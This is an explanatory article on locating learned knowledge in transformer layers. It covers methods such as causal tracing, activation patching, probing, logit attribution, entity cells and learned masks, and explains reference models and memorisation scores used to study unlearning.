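# Locating learned knowledge in the layers of a neural network: methods and reference models

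## What does it mean to say that a layer holds knowledge?

Knowledge localisation is the attempt to find which parts of a trained neural network carry a particular piece of knowledge, such as the fact that Paris is the capital of France. The parts may be whole layers or smaller units inside them, down to single weights. Some methods study only that network, while others compare it with a reference model, a second network trained as similarly as possible but without the examples from which the first learned the knowledge. Those examples are the target data, and the network whose training included them is the full model. Most of this research is on transformers, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude.

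People want to know where a model holds knowledge so that they can edit it, remove it, and check that the removal worked. When a company moves its headquarters, for example, a developer would like to correct that fact without training the model again. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes localisation as the standard first step of such edits. *TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites two reasons for removal, which researchers call unlearning. They are language models' tendency to reproduce private and copyrighted text, and the European right to be forgotten. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) points out that tests of a model's answers miss knowledge that remains recoverable inside it, and that a little further training can bring supposedly erased knowledge back. An auditor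 who knows which layers carried the fact can examine those layers directly.

### One prompt through a small transformer

For example, a transformer with six layers might be given the prompt "The capital of France is". The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In this example, each word is one token. The model then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the five vectors through the layers in order. A token's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state at that layer.

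Each layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block. The attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes how much weight to give that token and each earlier one, then adds a weighted mixture of their information to the token's vector. A head can therefore bring information about "France" to the final token "is". The MLP block works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by one table of numbers to get a longer list, whose entries are the block's neurons, applies a simple nonlinear function to them, and multiplies the result by a second table to return to the original length. Barez and colleagues describe the usual division of labour as heads routing information between positions, while MLP blocks often retrieve facts.

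Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it, so that, leaving aside some rescaling, a token's hidden state after layer 3 is

embedding + (attention₁ + MLP₁) + (attention₂ + MLP₂) + (attention₃ + MLP₃)

where the embedding is the vector the token started with. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Whatever layer 2 adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it, so a fact that turns up after layer 5 need not come from layer 5.

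After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state of "is" by an output table with one row for every token in its vocabulary. This gives each token a score, or logit, which the model converts into a probability. "Paris" should get the highest probability.

The numbers in all these tables are the weights. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every prompt. Hidden states exist only while the model processes a particular text. "Layer 12 holds the fact" can be a claim about the layer's weights or about its hidden states.

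### Three basic tools

Activation patching replaces a hidden state in one run of the model with one from another run and measures how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of running "The Colosseum is in" with states saved from "The Louvre is in" and checking whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from hidden states. If the probe does well on examples it was not trained on, the property can be recovered from those states, though later layers may not use it.

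The logit lens applies the model's final output step to an intermediate hidden state, to see which token the model would predict from that state. It can miss information that the middle layers store in a format the output step was not trained to decode.

### Four claims in one sentence

Saying that layer 12 holds a fact may mean that learning the fact changed that layer's weights, that an observer can read the fact from the layer's output, or that the model uses that output to answer. It may also mean that the fact first appears in that layer.

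Different senses of "holding knowledge" can point to different layers, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a six-layer transformer learned France's capital from a handful of documents, and that this training changed weights only in the MLP block of layer 2. When that block processes "France", it now adds a pattern to the residual stream that neither a simple probe nor the logit lens can decode as Paris. The MLP block of layer 3 had already learned to translate such patterns, and it adds the vector for Paris. In layer 4, an attention head copies that vector to the final token, and the model uses the copy to answer. The original vector stays at the "France" position, where no later layer uses it.

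| Layer | Learning changed its weights | Paris is readable at "France" | The model uses the state at "France" | Paris first appears at "France" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | yes | no |
| 2 | yes | no | yes | no |
| 3 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 to 6 | no | yes | no | no |

A researcher would fill the column on use by patching in the state from "The capital of Italy is" and checking whether the answer changes to Rome. It does change when the state is patched after layer 1, even though that layer contributes nothing about capitals, because the patched state carries the identity of the country. Layer 3 passes three of the four tests although learning did not change it, and the probe finds nothing at the layer that learning did change. The table also depends on which token the researcher examines. At the final token, Paris first appears after layer 4 and stays readable and in use through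 the last layer.

Layer 2's code is arguably already the fact in another form, so the layer where a fact "first appears" always depends on the method used to detect it.

The layers where a probe can read information can differ from the layers where the network uses it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a 12-layer vision transformer, which treats small pieces of an image as tokens, to count simple shapes. They took the hidden state of one shape from an image with two shapes and patched it into the same position in an image with only that shape. In the middle layers, this changed the model's count from one to two, even though probes could barely read the count from such states. In the final layers, probes read the count with over 90% accuracy, but patching the same tokens did not change the model's count. Choosing a layer by probe accuracy would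 therefore have led to one where these states no longer affected the output.

In a much smaller setting, the experimenter can know the right answer in advance. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer models to close nested brackets. From the models, they could read the nesting depth, the distance between brackets in the nesting structure, and which open bracket had to be closed next. Blocking the attention link from a closing bracket to its partner cut accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967 out of 1, compared with 0.014 for a random link. Deleting the directions in the residual stream that encoded depth had almost no effect, and neither did deleting only a few of those that encoded distance. But when they intervened on the quantities from which the attention head computes its weights, they found that depth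 and distance did play a part in the routing. Whether information appears to be readable but unused therefore depends on where one intervenes.

*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion in language models. When a model compared two numbers, interventions on early layers shifted the result by 2.8 percentage points on a baseline of 78.6%. Late layers arranged the numbers in an orderly geometry but did not influence the comparison, though they may serve some other task.

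Some philosophers hold that information must be used to count as a representation. Harding's criteria, which *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses, require that the system use the information for the task in question. *Use and usability* (2026) similarly suggests that information one brain area formats but never passes on may not count as a representation. *Representation in large language models* objects to tying the definition to particular tasks, because that makes it less general. The stricter definition is also risky for someone who wants to delete private data, since an attacker may be able to extract information that the model doesn't use.

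### Necessary, sufficient and specific

A part of a network is necessary for a piece of knowledge if removing the part destroys the knowledge. It is sufficient if supplying the part restores the knowledge where it was missing. It is specific if removing or supplying the part leaves other knowledge unaffected.

Necessity and sufficiency do not imply each other. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine two components, A and B, that feed a third, C. If C needs both inputs, corrupting either one breaks the answer, but restoring only one in a corrupted run does not bring the answer back, so each is necessary and neither is sufficient. If C works with either input, each is sufficient and neither is necessary. Networks often have such backups, so a researcher who removes parts one at a time may conclude that none of them holds the fact.

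Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, searched for sets of attention heads and MLP neurons that meet all three conditions for a single fact asked in a single way. For the question "What is the capital of France?", setting the chosen parts to zero should stop the model from answering "Paris". They then replaced "France" with placeholder letters and restored only the chosen parts' original activations, which should bring that answer back. Neither step should affect the model's answers about other capitals, or about France's capital in a multiple-choice or true-or-false question.

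They found such sets in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, using facts about countries' official languages. Zeroing the chosen parts cut accuracy on the intended question by 29% to 89%, depending on its format, and by at most 8% on anything else. Putting the parts back recovered 69% to 102% of the accuracy lost to the placeholder. The search prevented sets for different formats from overlapping, but they were still almost disjoint without that rule. The researchers note that a set which restores an answer may not contain everything the model has stored about the fact. Even so, someone who uses open questions to locate a fact and then edits it may leave the multiple-choice version intact.

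The knowledge to be located must also be clearly defined. In these studies, a fact is usually a triplet, such as (France, capital-of, Paris), and a model that has learned it should be able to produce it in response to many wordings. A verbatim text is one exact sequence of tokens, so researchers test for it by giving the model the opening and measuring the probability of each token that follows. Paraphrases don't count. A skill, such as counting or closing brackets, has no single answer, so researchers test it with a set of problems, and any location they find has been shown only for that set. Specificity is hardest to judge for skills, because the boundaries between them are less clear than those between facts.

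### What one model cannot show

Even if a part passes all of these tests, that does not show that the model learned the knowledge there from the target data. That conclusion depends on what the model would have contained without training on that data, and the model being tested was trained on it.

Kim and colleagues used TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about 200 invented authors, so no model could have learned about them elsewhere. Their reference model, a version of Llama with 8 billion parameters, was trained on TOFU without the target data, which covered 5% of the authors. Given the preceding part of each answer about those unseen authors, it still predicted the next token correctly 61% of the time. Asked to name an author born in Tokyo on a certain day in 1952, the full model answered Takashi Nakamura and the reference model Hiroshi Saito. The reference model's answer was grammatical,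 included the details supplied by the question and gave a plausible Japanese name. In the full model's answer, only the choice of name came from the target data, so a probe for "Japanese name" would probably succeed on both models, at whatever layer.

Lee and colleagues partly address this by scoring only names and similar details, because any competent model can predict the phrases around them. But a model can also guess a name correctly, or get part of it right.

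Patching within one model has a related weakness, which Kim and colleagues illustrate with causal tracing, a form of patching that restores hidden states in a run with a corrupted subject. In the prompt "The Space Needle is located in", researchers corrupt the words "Space Needle" with noise, then restore one hidden state from a clean run, and the model again predicts "Seattle". The restored state may have carried the city, or it may have carried only the name of the landmark, with later layers supplying the city because the model has learned where the Space Needle is. To tell these apart, a researcher needs later layers that never learned the fact.

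## How is knowledge traced to layers and components within a single model?

A researcher who has only one trained model needs another basis for comparison, such as a second prompt, shuffled labels, or other facts that an intervention should not change. The choice of comparison affects which layers and components appear to hold the knowledge.

### Causal tracing

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, the form of patching used in the Space Needle example. The experiments mainly used GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model with 1.5 billion parameters, and 1,000 factual prompts that it completed correctly. Causal tracing runs the model three times on each prompt.

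1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researchers save the hidden state of every token at every layer. The model gives "Seattle" a probability P.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens before the first layer. The noise has three times the standard deviation of the embeddings themselves. The probability of "Seattle" falls to P\*.
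3. In the restoration run, they start from the noisy embeddings again, but at one chosen token and layer they overwrite the hidden state with the one saved from the clean run. The later layers then compute as usual and give "Seattle" a probability P\*restored.

Two differences summarise the result:

total effect = P − P\*

indirect effect of the restored state = P\*restored − P\*

The researchers repeat the third run for every token and layer to map the indirect effects. They use ten noise samples per prompt and average over all prompts.

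On average, the noise cut the probability of the correct answer from 27% to about 8.5%, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single hidden state at the last token of the subject, after layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring states at the last token of the prompt also had strong effects in the final layers, as expected, because the model computes its answer from the last of these states.

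Meng and colleagues then restored the outputs of MLP blocks or attention blocks instead of whole hidden states. Restoring one block at a time had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers together. At the last subject token, this recovered up to 6.6 points for MLP blocks, compared with 1.6 for attention blocks. They also restored a hidden state while holding the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers lost their effect while states in higher layers kept it, which suggests that the low-layer states had worked through the MLP blocks between them and the higher layers.

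From this they concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall facts about a subject while processing its last token. They conjectured that any of these blocks could store any fact equally well, and did not single out one layer. Maps for models with 6 and 20 billion parameters looked similar, though the peaks fell in different layers. Some facts did not fit the pattern. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows" rather than the last one, so an average map can be wrong about the specific fact a researcher wants to find.

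The baseline in causal tracing is the same prompt with a damaged subject. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a state restored at one layer was computed from clean versions of all the earlier layers. A high score at layer 15 may therefore reflect computation in layers 0 to 14. The baseline also cannot separate the fact from the subject's identity, as the Space Needle example showed.

### Noise or a different subject

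The size of the MLP peak depends heavily on how the researcher corrupts the prompt. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared adding noise with replacing the subject with a similar one. Zhang and Nanda built 145 pairs of prompts with the same number of tokens but different answers, such as one about the Eiffel Tower and one about the Colosseum. They then restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time at the last subject token of GPT-2 XL. The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but that peak was barely visible with a replaced subject. When they varied the number of layers restored together, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

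One possible reason is that noise removes more information than swapping subjects does. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum are both landmarks in European capitals, so swapping one for the other preserves that shared information, while noise destroys it. Patching after a swap therefore cannot find the parts of the model that process it. Some of the peak under noise may come from restoring this general information about the subject, which would make many cities more likely answers.

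Zhang and Nanda suspect another cause, that noise puts the model into states that never occurred in training. Their evidence comes from a different task, in which GPT-2 small should complete "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier research had found attention heads that attend from the final token to the correct name and copy it. On normal prompts, these heads place 0.58 of their attention on "Mary". If "Mary" replaces the second "John", they attend to "John" in the same way. If noise is added to the second "John" instead, their attention is split, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other.

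The researchers also restored the heads that direct the name-copying heads, which brought back the model's full preference for "Mary" after a replacement but only about half of it after noise. The noise had apparently disturbed more than the information about which name came second.

Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and do not claim that the peaks under noise are illusory. The difference went the other way when GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, did addition and subtraction. There, replacing the numbers gave a peak up to four times as sharp as adding noise did. Zhang and Nanda still recommend replacement wherever a suitable substitute exists. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, researchers had largely stopped using noise by 2024, especially because it sometimes fails to corrupt the answer. With slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can still answer correctly.

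A replacement identifies only the parts of the model that handle what differs between the two prompts. In the Colosseum example from Heimersheim and Nanda, the prompt about the Louvre identifies the parts that handle the landmark, while an Italian translation would identify those that handle the language. Changing "in the city of" to "in the country of" would identify the parts that determine which property of the landmark the model recalls. Testing only one of these pairs may miss parts that the answer depends on.

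The results also depend on how the effect of patching is measured. Meng and colleagues used the probability of the correct answer. Another option is the logit difference, which is the correct answer's logit minus that of a wrong answer, such as "Paris" minus "Rome". Zhang and Nanda added up the effects over all layers and compared the last subject token with the middle subject tokens. With replacement, the last token's effect was 4.33 times as large when measured by probability, but 1.22 times as large when measured by logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger effect when noise was combined with the logit difference. Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference, partly because corrupting the prompt can bring the probability close to zero. The probability then has little room to fall, so patching cannot reveal parts of the model that make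 the correct answer less likely.

The token position where restoring a state recovers the answer can also differ between models. Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, patched pairs of prompts that differed only in the year, and so in who held a certain post. They scored recovery from 0 (the corrupted run) to 1 (the clean run). In Llama-2 and Mistral, restoring the state at the name of the country, team or company brought recovery to 1.06 and 0.94. In Llama-3.1, Qwen-2.5 and two Gemma models, restoring that state never brought recovery above 0.012, while restoring the state at the last token brought almost full recovery. The researchers attribute the difference to the extra tokens that the chat format of those four models places before an answer. With only six models, other differences between them could also explain it.

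### Windows of several layers

Because Meng and colleagues restored ten MLP layers at once, the value they plotted at layer 17 measures the combined effect of layers 13 to 22. To test whether a window's effect is just the sum of its layers' effects, Zhang and Nanda restored each MLP layer separately, summed the effects of neighbouring layers, and compared the sums with the effects of restoring those layers together. When they corrupted the input with noise and measured the effect in probability, as in the original study, the joint peak was 1.40 times the summed peak for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. The peak for single layers was weak.

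Part of such a gap can come from how models turn logits into probabilities. Suppose that a corrupted prompt gives the right answer a probability of 1%, and that restoring either of two layers raises its logit by 2. Each layer alone brings the probability to about 7%, a gain of 6 points. Restoring both as a window raises the logit by 4 and brings the probability to about 36%. The window's gain is 35 points, while the single-layer gains add up to only 12, even though each layer adds the same amount to the logit whether or not the other is restored.

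This cannot be the whole explanation, because windows usually also had the higher peak when the effect was measured by logit difference. Zhang and Nanda suggest that restoring the layers in a window together keeps corrupted information from flowing through them. The layers may also jointly carry out a computation that none of them completes alone. Zhang and Nanda advise patching single layers first and using windows only if the single-layer effects are small. Patching a window makes a weak effect easier to detect but harder to locate.

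### Probing layer by layer

To find where information is readable, a researcher collects the hidden state of the same token from many prompts and trains a separate probe for each layer. The usual probe is linear, which means it multiplies each entry of the hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. The researcher tests each probe on new examples and reports the layer whose probe scores highest.

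A probe can score well without using anything the model learned, so researchers compare it with controls. In a control task, they keep the hidden states but replace the real labels with random ones, for example by assigning each country to an arbitrary category. Nothing in the model corresponds to these categories, so a probe that still does well on new sentences about the same countries must have memorised each country's label. The difference between the real score and the control score is a fairer measure of what the hidden states contribute. But randomising the labels also breaks their link to any property that correlates with the real label, so a control task cannot reveal that the probe is using such a property instead.

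Another control is an untrained network with the same architecture and random weights. Its hidden states still depend on the words in the prompt, so a probe can often recover information that follows from those words alone. If a probe reached 90% accuracy on the trained network and 85% on the untrained one, most of its accuracy would not depend on learned knowledge. The remaining difference could come from anything in the training data, including ordinary vocabulary and grammar, so this control cannot show which examples the model learned the probed information from.

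Elbadry and colleagues give an example of a correlated property that changed the apparent location. They tested whether hidden states reveal that a fact has changed since the model's cutoff, the date its training data ended. They used Wikidata, a public database, to write 3,511 questions about posts and ownership, such as who coached a football team in a given year. They counted a fact as outdated if the answer at the model's cutoff differed from the answer in April 2026. To keep the probes from memorising individual facts, they put all questions about the same fact in either the training set or the test set.

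Outdated facts came up mostly in questions about recent years, so a probe could do well using only the year in the question. The researchers therefore trained and tested a second set of probes only on questions about years after each model's cutoff. The table compares the results by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random outdated fact above a random unchanged one. Guessing gives 0.5.

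| Model | Best layer, all years | Best layer, years after the cutoff | Shift | AUROC, all years | AUROC, after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 30 | 28 | −2 | 0.975 | 0.914 |
| Mistral-7B | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0.973 | 0.925 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 | 27 | +9 | 0.959 | 0.923 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 8 | 22 | +14 | 0.961 | 0.827 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10 | 28 | +18 | 0.961 | 0.801 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10 | 16 | +6 | 0.942 | 0.828 |

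The best layer changed in five of the six models. Shuffling the labels would not have revealed the problem, because it would also have removed their connection with the year.

The new best layers are also imprecise locations. After the correction, the top five layers in every model scored within 0.007 AUROC of one another, which is less than the 0.010 to 0.015 margin of error on the reported scores. When scores are this close, a small change in the data can make a distant layer the highest-scoring one. This may explain some of the 18-layer shift in Gemma-2-9B.

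The probe might also have learned which posts change hands often. Elbadry and colleagues tested this with a formula that used only the rate of past changes and the time since the cutoff. It reached an AUROC of 0.709, compared with 0.905 for the probe on the same questions. They then gave pairs of models with different cutoffs the same questions about facts that had changed between the two dates. The model with the earlier cutoff got the higher score in at least 97.5% of comparisons. This is strong evidence that the signal doesn't depend only on the question, but each model had its own probe, trained on labels for its own cutoff, so some of the difference may come from the probes.

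### Attributing an answer to heads and neurons

Direct logit attribution divides the score of an answer among the parts of the network. The final hidden state is a sum of the parts' outputs, so, leaving aside rescaling, the logit for "Paris" in the six-layer example is also a sum:

logit(Paris) = u · embedding + u · attention₁ + u · MLP₁ + … + u · attention₆ + u · MLP₆

Here u is the row for "Paris" in the output table, and the dot means multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. Each term is one part's direct contribution at the final token. In the hypothetical network of the previous section, the method would credit "Paris" to the attention head in layer 4 and not to the MLP blocks in layers 2 and 3, because those blocks wrote their outputs at the position of "France". The method implicitly compares each part with one that adds nothing, and it misses parts that act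 only through others.

The method can also give nearly the same result whether or not the model has the right fact. Elbadry and colleagues compared wrong answers that named a former holder of a post with wrong answers that matched no recorded holder. In both cases, the contributions of the MLP blocks peaked at the same layer and followed similar patterns across layers, with correlations between 0.815 and 0.997. Yet a probe could tell the two kinds of answer apart with an AUROC of at least 0.89. A layer that contributes strongly to the output may therefore help to produce answers in general.

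Patching individual heads also captures their indirect effects, but the result depends on which words the researcher changes. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John" in the task with John and Mary, they detected at most one of the three known name-copying heads. When they corrupted the first two names instead, most versions of the method found all three. If researchers remove heads, backup heads can compensate for the loss. In a study cited by Heimersheim and Nanda, backups made up for about 70% of the lost contribution.

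Neurons are too numerous for this approach. A model with 7 billion parameters can have over 500,000 of them in its MLP blocks, and patching needs a separate run for each. A cheaper approximation uses gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as a neuron's activation changes:

estimated effect = (clean activation − corrupted activation) × gradient

One backward pass gives the gradients for all neurons. The estimate assumes that the output changes at a constant rate between the two activations, and it can be far off when the rate varies, for example when another neuron compensates for the change.

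### Entity cells

In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that respond to one particular person, place or thing. They call these neurons entity cells, after the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds to a single familiar person. They used 200 popular entities, with prompts that mentioned different things about each one, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump".

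They recorded every MLP neuron at the last token of the name. To make neurons comparable, they subtracted each neuron's average activation on 399 generic prompts and divided by its standard deviation on those prompts. This gives a standardised activation z. They then ranked the neurons by

stability = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

where both statistics run over the prompts about one entity. A neuron with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1 scores 100, while one with the same mean and a standard deviation of 5 scores 20. The highest-ranked neuron became the candidate cell for that entity.

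In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, 99.0% of the entities had their top neuron in layers 0 to 5. In four models from other families, the top neurons were more spread out and generally deeper, so knowledge about entities is not concentrated in the early layers of every model.

To test what the cells do, the researchers then multiplied the activation of the Obama cell by −3. The model's score for recalling facts about Barack Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. In a similar test, 131 of the 200 cells affected their own entity without disrupting the model. Multiplying by a negative number reverses a neuron's effect instead of just removing it, so the test is weaker evidence that the cell is necessary than setting its activation to zero would have been.

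To test sufficiency, they replaced the name in a question with "X" and gave "X" the average hidden state of many entities. They then set one cell to a value typical of the missing entity. They used 109 questions for which the correct answer was among the model's top five predictions when the name was present. With the right cell, the correct answer returned to the top five for 63.3% of questions, compared with 1.8% for another entity's cell and 1.8% for the average state alone. The 63.3% figure may overstate the usual effect, since they chose the best strength for each entity from a range of 1 to 200. Results were weaker in the other families. Of 40 usable cells in Llama-3.1-8B, only 5 passed a test of this kind, compared with 23 of 37 in OLMo-7B.

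The cells seem to help the model identify who or what a text is about. One cell can restore answers to different questions about the same person, so it probably does not store the answers itself. This is compatible with Meng and colleagues' account, in which later MLP blocks use the subject's identity to retrieve its properties.

It is less clear that a cell stands for exactly one entity. Yona and colleagues found the same top cell for most misspellings of Barack Obama's name, for "FBI" and its full form, and for "Paris" in several scripts. But in their list, the city of Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid also share a cell, as do Troy and Helen of Troy. The names in each pair end in the same word, which is where the researchers measured the neurons. Their baselines were generic prompts and cells that belong to other entities, and neither rules out that a cell responds to a word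 several names share. The ranking may also be unstable, because they report using only two prompts per entity, which is very few for estimating a standard deviation.

### Learning which parts to remove

The methods described so far score parts one by one or in fixed groups. Elhelo and colleagues instead trained a mask, a list that assigns 1 to each attention head and MLP neuron to keep and 0 to each one to remove. They trained a separate mask for each combination of a fact and a question format. Each entry started as a continuous number between 0 and 1 so that training could adjust it gradually. They rounded it to 0 or 1 when running the model and ignored the rounding when computing gradients.

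Training minimises a loss with four terms:

loss = necessity + sufficiency + specificity + 10 × sparsity

- The necessity term is the squared difference between the probability of the correct answer after removal and the level of pure guessing. That level is 0 for open questions, 0.25 for four options and 0.5 for two. For questions with options, an extra term raises the probability of the wrong options, so that the model still chooses one of them.
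- The sufficiency term is the squared difference between two probabilities of the correct answer, one on the intact prompt and one on the placeholder prompt with the selected parts restored.
- The specificity term penalises changes to other facts in the same format and to the same fact in other formats. It applies to both removal and restoration.
- The sparsity term grows with the share of heads and neurons that the mask selects.

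The researchers tested each mask on wordings and other facts left out of its training. The results for official languages in the previous section, with drops of 29% to 89% on the target and at most 8% elsewhere, were typical. In Gemma-2 27B, removal cut accuracy on the target by 10% to 93% and changed it elsewhere by at most 2%. Restoration could recover more than 100% of the lost accuracy when the patched model slightly outperformed the model with the intact prompt.

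Elhelo and colleagues conclude that the model encodes a fact separately for different formats. They observed neither of the two effects expected if the model stored each fact once and used separate machinery to read it out in each format. In that case, removing the store should damage the fact in every format, and removing one format's machinery should damage every fact in that format.

A mask could produce the same pattern by slightly weakening both the stored fact and the format's machinery. Suppose an answer comes out right when their strengths add up to at least 1.0, and each is normally 0.6. If the mask takes 0.15 from each, the targeted combination falls to 0.9 and the answer fails. Other facts in that format, and the same fact in other formats, lose only 0.15 and stay at 1.05. Training rewards this outcome because the specificity term penalises any mask that removes the whole store.

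Some of the results do suggest separate encodings. When the researchers dropped the rule against overlap, the neuron sets for two formats shared on average 5% of their combined members. Random sets from the same layers shared 0.4%, so the overlap was larger than chance but still small. Elhelo and colleagues leave for future work a test of whether the search can also find two separate sets for the same fact in the same format. If it can, finding separate sets for different formats would be only weak evidence that the model encodes the fact separately for each format.

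The researchers also looked for separate encodings during training. They tested 105 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B, from early training to the finished model, on 230 facts in six formats. If a model retrieves a fact from one store, then once it knows the fact in one format, it should also know it in any other format it has mastered. The researchers counted a fact as known in a format when the average probability of the correct answer, adjusted for guessing, exceeded 0.6. They counted a format as mastered when the model knew at least a quarter of the facts in it. In 47.9% of the 1,031 testable combinations of fact and format, the model did not know the fact in that format by the expected time. In a 32-billion-parameter model the figure was 50.3%, though it fell to 33.5% when they raised the threshold for knowing a fact to 0.8.

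These failures could occur even without separate storage. When the model first knew a fact in multiple-choice form, the fact appeared on time in most other formats in only 3% to 42% of cases. When it first knew a fact in a format that required it to produce the answer, the figure was 40% to 90%. Recognising an answer may take a weaker memory than producing one, as it often does for people. If so, a single store that grows stronger during training would also make facts appear in multiple-choice questions first.

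Removing one of these sets does not reliably remove the fact. The researchers asked Gemma-2-9B which countries famous landmarks are in, and had it either answer immediately or reason step by step first. Removing the set for the format in use cut accuracy by 20% to 72% for immediate answers, but only by 12% to 30% after reasoning. The reasoning seems to draw on sets that belong to other formats, since removing one of those hurt reasoned answers more than immediate ones.

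The baselines for a mask are other facts, other formats and a prompt without the subject, all tested on the same trained model. These comparisons can show that the parts selected by the mask matter more for one fact than for another, but not that those parts changed when the model learned the fact.

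## What is a reference model, and how is one trained?

A reference model approximates the network that the same training would have produced without the target data. Kim and colleagues compare this model with the full model and conclude that unlearning should preserve the computation the two share and remove only what the reference model lacks.

The quantity that a reference model helps to estimate is

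effect of the target data = average of M(A(D)) − average of M(A(D without T))

Here D is the whole training set, T is the target data, and A is the training procedure, so A(D) is the model trained on D. M is any measurement of a trained model, such as the probability it gives to "Takashi Nakamura" as the answer to a question, or the accuracy of a probe at layer 12. The averages are over repeated training runs, because training involves chance.

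T has to include every text the model learned the knowledge from. Thousands of web pages mention that Paris is the capital of France, and a model trained without one of them would still learn it from the others. So researchers mostly use text about invented people or text written after the rest of the training data.

### The memorisation score

The definition comes from research on single training examples. Vitaly Feldman introduced it for classifiers in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019). A training procedure memorises an example's label if the resulting model predicts that label, but would be unlikely to do so had the example been missing. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, measured this for image classifiers with the score

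mem(i) = Pr(correct label for image i after training with it) − Pr(correct label for image i after training without it)

For example, an ordinary photograph of a bee might get the right label in 100% of the runs that included it and 97% of the runs that didn't, for a score of 0.03. If someone had labelled a photograph of a bee "bicycle", nearly every run that included it might reproduce that label, and almost none of the others would, for a score close to 1. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, about 32% of the training images had an estimated score of at least 0.3. The images with high scores were mislabelled, ambiguous, or valid but unusual.

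The probabilities are taken over the randomness of training, including the random starting weights. Comparing just one model trained with an image to one trained without it can therefore give a misleading result. If models trained without the image label it correctly 30% of the time, there is a 30% chance that the one model trained without it will do so, making the image seem not to be memorised at all.

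### Estimating the score without retraining for every example

Measuring the score directly takes a separate set of training runs for each example. A researcher needs about 1/σ² runs without that example to reduce the standard deviation of the estimate to σ. For 50,000 images and σ = 0.1, that is 50,000 × 100 = 5 million runs.

Feldman and Zhang instead trained each model on a random 70% of the data. Every image is then missing from about 30% of the models, so the same models serve for all images:

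estimated mem(i) = share correct among models trained with i − share correct among models trained without i

They trained 4,000 models on CIFAR-100, a set of 50,000 small training images, and 2,000 on ImageNet. According to their error bound, the typical error for 4,000 models is at most about 0.035.

The estimate measures something slightly different from the original score, because the rest of the training set also varies. Suppose that a dataset contains the same mislabelled image twice. Removing one copy from the full dataset changes nothing, since the model still learns the label from the other, so the exact score is 0. In a random 70% subset, the second copy is missing about 30% of the time, so the estimate is about 0.3. With 25% subsets, it would be about 0.75. Removing both copies together has an effect close to 1, even though each copy's exact score is 0. A reference model for a fact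 that appears in several documents must therefore be trained without any of them.

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues applied the method to text in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021). They measured the share of a document's tokens that a model predicts correctly from the preceding ones. For each of three datasets, they trained 400 models of 112 million parameters, each on a random 25% of the data, so about 100 models were trained on any given document and about 300 were not. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates their definition of counterfactual memorization.

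A news report about a Texas student's suspension scored 0.28. An automated notice about stock options scored 0.036, because models that were not trained on it could still predict it from the many almost identical notices they had seen. The hardest documents also scored low, because even the models trained on them had failed to learn them.

van den Burg and Williams (2021), in *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models*, made two changes for models that generate data. They used the difference in log-probability, because a whole image or text has such a small probability that plain differences are hard to interpret. A score of 10 means that training on an example made it e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely. They also replaced random subsets with K-fold splits. This method divides the data into K equal parts, trains K models that each leave out one part, and repeats the process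 with new random divisions. With ten parts and ten repetitions, 100 models give every example exactly 10 runs without it and 90 with it. Random subsets leave those numbers to chance. In *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025), for instance, 100 models each trained on a random 80% of the data, so each example was missing from only about 20 of them.

### Why a score is not enough

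To locate knowledge in a network, a researcher needs a second network that lacks it and whose layers can be examined. This rules out most methods that take less computation than retraining. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, describe one that counts how often a model misclassifies an example during a single training run. The resulting ranking correlates at 0.85 with one based on retraining, but the method doesn't produce a second network.

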